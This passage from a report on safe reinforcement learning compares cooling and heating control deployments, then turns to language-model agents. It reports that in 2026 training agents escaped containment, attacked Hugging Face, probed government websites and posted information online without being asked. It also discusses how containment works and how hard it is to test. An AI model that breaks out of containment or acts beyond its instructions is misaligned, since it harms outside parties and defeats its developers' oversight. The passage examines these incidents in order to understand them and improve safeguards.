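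| | Server floor | Server rooms in China | Heating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | Control ranges from past operation | Industry limit of 25 °C and advice from site engineers | Preset range for the storage temperature |
| Live exploration | 3 hours | None | None |
| Other training data | None | 15 and 20 months of records | A simulator adjusted to match the plant |
| Protection | Limits on each control and on sudden changes | Old controllers kept most units at first | Automatic return to the old controller |
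| Result | About 9% potential cost saving | 14 to 21% energy saving | Worse than the old controller |

On the server floor, the agent controlled the fan speed and water valve of each of several dozen cooling units. Every 30 seconds, the exploration rule changed each control $u$ by a random amount $v$, which could not exceed $\Delta$ in either direction:

$$u_{t+1} = \max\bigl(u_{min},\; \min(u_{max},\; u_t + v)\bigr)$$

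If a fan has run at between 50 and 80 per cent of full speed, and $\Delta$ is 5 percentage points, a fan at 78 per cent can move in one step to anywhere between 73 and 80 per cent. After three hours, or 360 steps, the agent had enough data to fit a simple linear model. It then used the model to plan within the same control limits.

Lazic and colleagues compared this model, trained on three hours of exploration, with one trained on a week of records from the old controllers. The second model had 56 times as much data, but its control cost was about 7 per cent higher under comparable conditions. The old controllers had kept the plant in such a narrow range that their records contained little information about what would happen outside it. This result is a strong argument for some exploration when the limits are trustworthy.

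Because the limits applied to each control separately, the random changes could produce combinations that the plant had never used, such as many fans running slowly at once. Lazic and colleagues describe no automatic fallback for such a case. They estimated the saving from about a day of operation with each version of their controller, and said a precise figure would need longer tests. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in later live experiments by DeepMind and Google at two other facilities.

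The operator of the Chinese data centre tolerated no violations, so Zhan and colleagues could not explore there. Their agent learned from about 180,000 records for one room and 140,000 for the other, which made up for some of the narrowness that Lazic and colleagues had found in a single week. It also used a model designed to respect a symmetry found in physical laws. The reward included this penalty for each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers:

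$$\ln\bigl(1 + e^{\,T - 25}\bigr)$$

The penalty is about 0.05 at 22 °C and 0.69 at the 25 °C limit, then rises by nearly 1 for each further degree. This gives the agent a reason to slow down before it reaches the limit, but the formula doesn't prevent it from going higher.

The operator provided a stronger safeguard by handing over control in stages. At first, the agent ran only four of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, while the old controllers ran the rest. After those tests went well, the operator let the agent run six units and then all of them. Zhan and colleagues tested riskier methods on a separate set of 22 servers, where two of the methods saved energy but let the air get too warm.

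They report no violations in 2,000 hours. This is impressive for a working data centre, but if violations occurred at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be consistent with up to 13 a year. Because of the staged handover, the agent also lacked full control for some of those hours.

The heating network had the clearest fallback. If the temperature in its storage tank left the permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old controller took over until the temperature returned. This kind of fallback starts only after a limit has been crossed, so it works for a tank that warms slowly but would not prevent a fall down a stairwell.

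In simulation, the agent ran the heating network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the old controller. Over three days in the real factory, the agent cost 8.6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the old controller 8.3. The agent also let the water fall 3.5 degrees below its target temperature, compared with 1.1 for the old controller. The two real runs started from different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but the simulated advantage clearly did not carry over. Lademann and colleagues think learning in the live plant is feasible but would require safe exploration and high sample efficiency.

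In all three plants, people supplied the limits and sensors measured how close the system was to them.

### Agents with access to computers

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which can browse websites and run programs. The main protection for these agents is often *containment*, or separating the training environment from real systems. In 2026 some of OpenAI's agents reached real systems anyway. In one incident, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI halted some of its work after the attack became public in July.

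OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in September, hours after disclosing that agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It later explained that it had stopped after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

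OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. It used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its containment, fixed those they found and restarted training on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that training now runs without internet access. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

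Containment protects a robot without teaching it a safety boundary. A locked door in front of a stairwell works from the first episode, whatever the robot's policy, and requires no examples of falls. But if someone leaves the door open, the robot may drive through because it has learned nothing about stairs. A robot with a reliable safety critic would stop even at an unfamiliar stairwell, but the critic needs either examples of danger or prior knowledge.

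Those examples are hard to label for a computer agent. A fall is obvious at once, but Condon describes a case in which agents found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI did not disclose until September that it was reviewing the summer's incidents. A safety critic trained on such events would receive its cost signal weeks or months late, after the agent's policy had changed.

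Containment is also hard to test. A long run without incidents is weak evidence that containment will hold for the next model, because a more capable agent may find a way out that earlier agents missed. A deliberate search for weaknesses, like the one OpenAI carried out, provides better evidence, though it can't show that none remain.

Cutting off the internet removes many ways for an agent to do harm during training. It also prevents the agent from practising on live websites, where its developers could observe whether it respects limits it will meet after release. Simulated websites can fill part of this gap, as long as they resemble the real ones closely enough.
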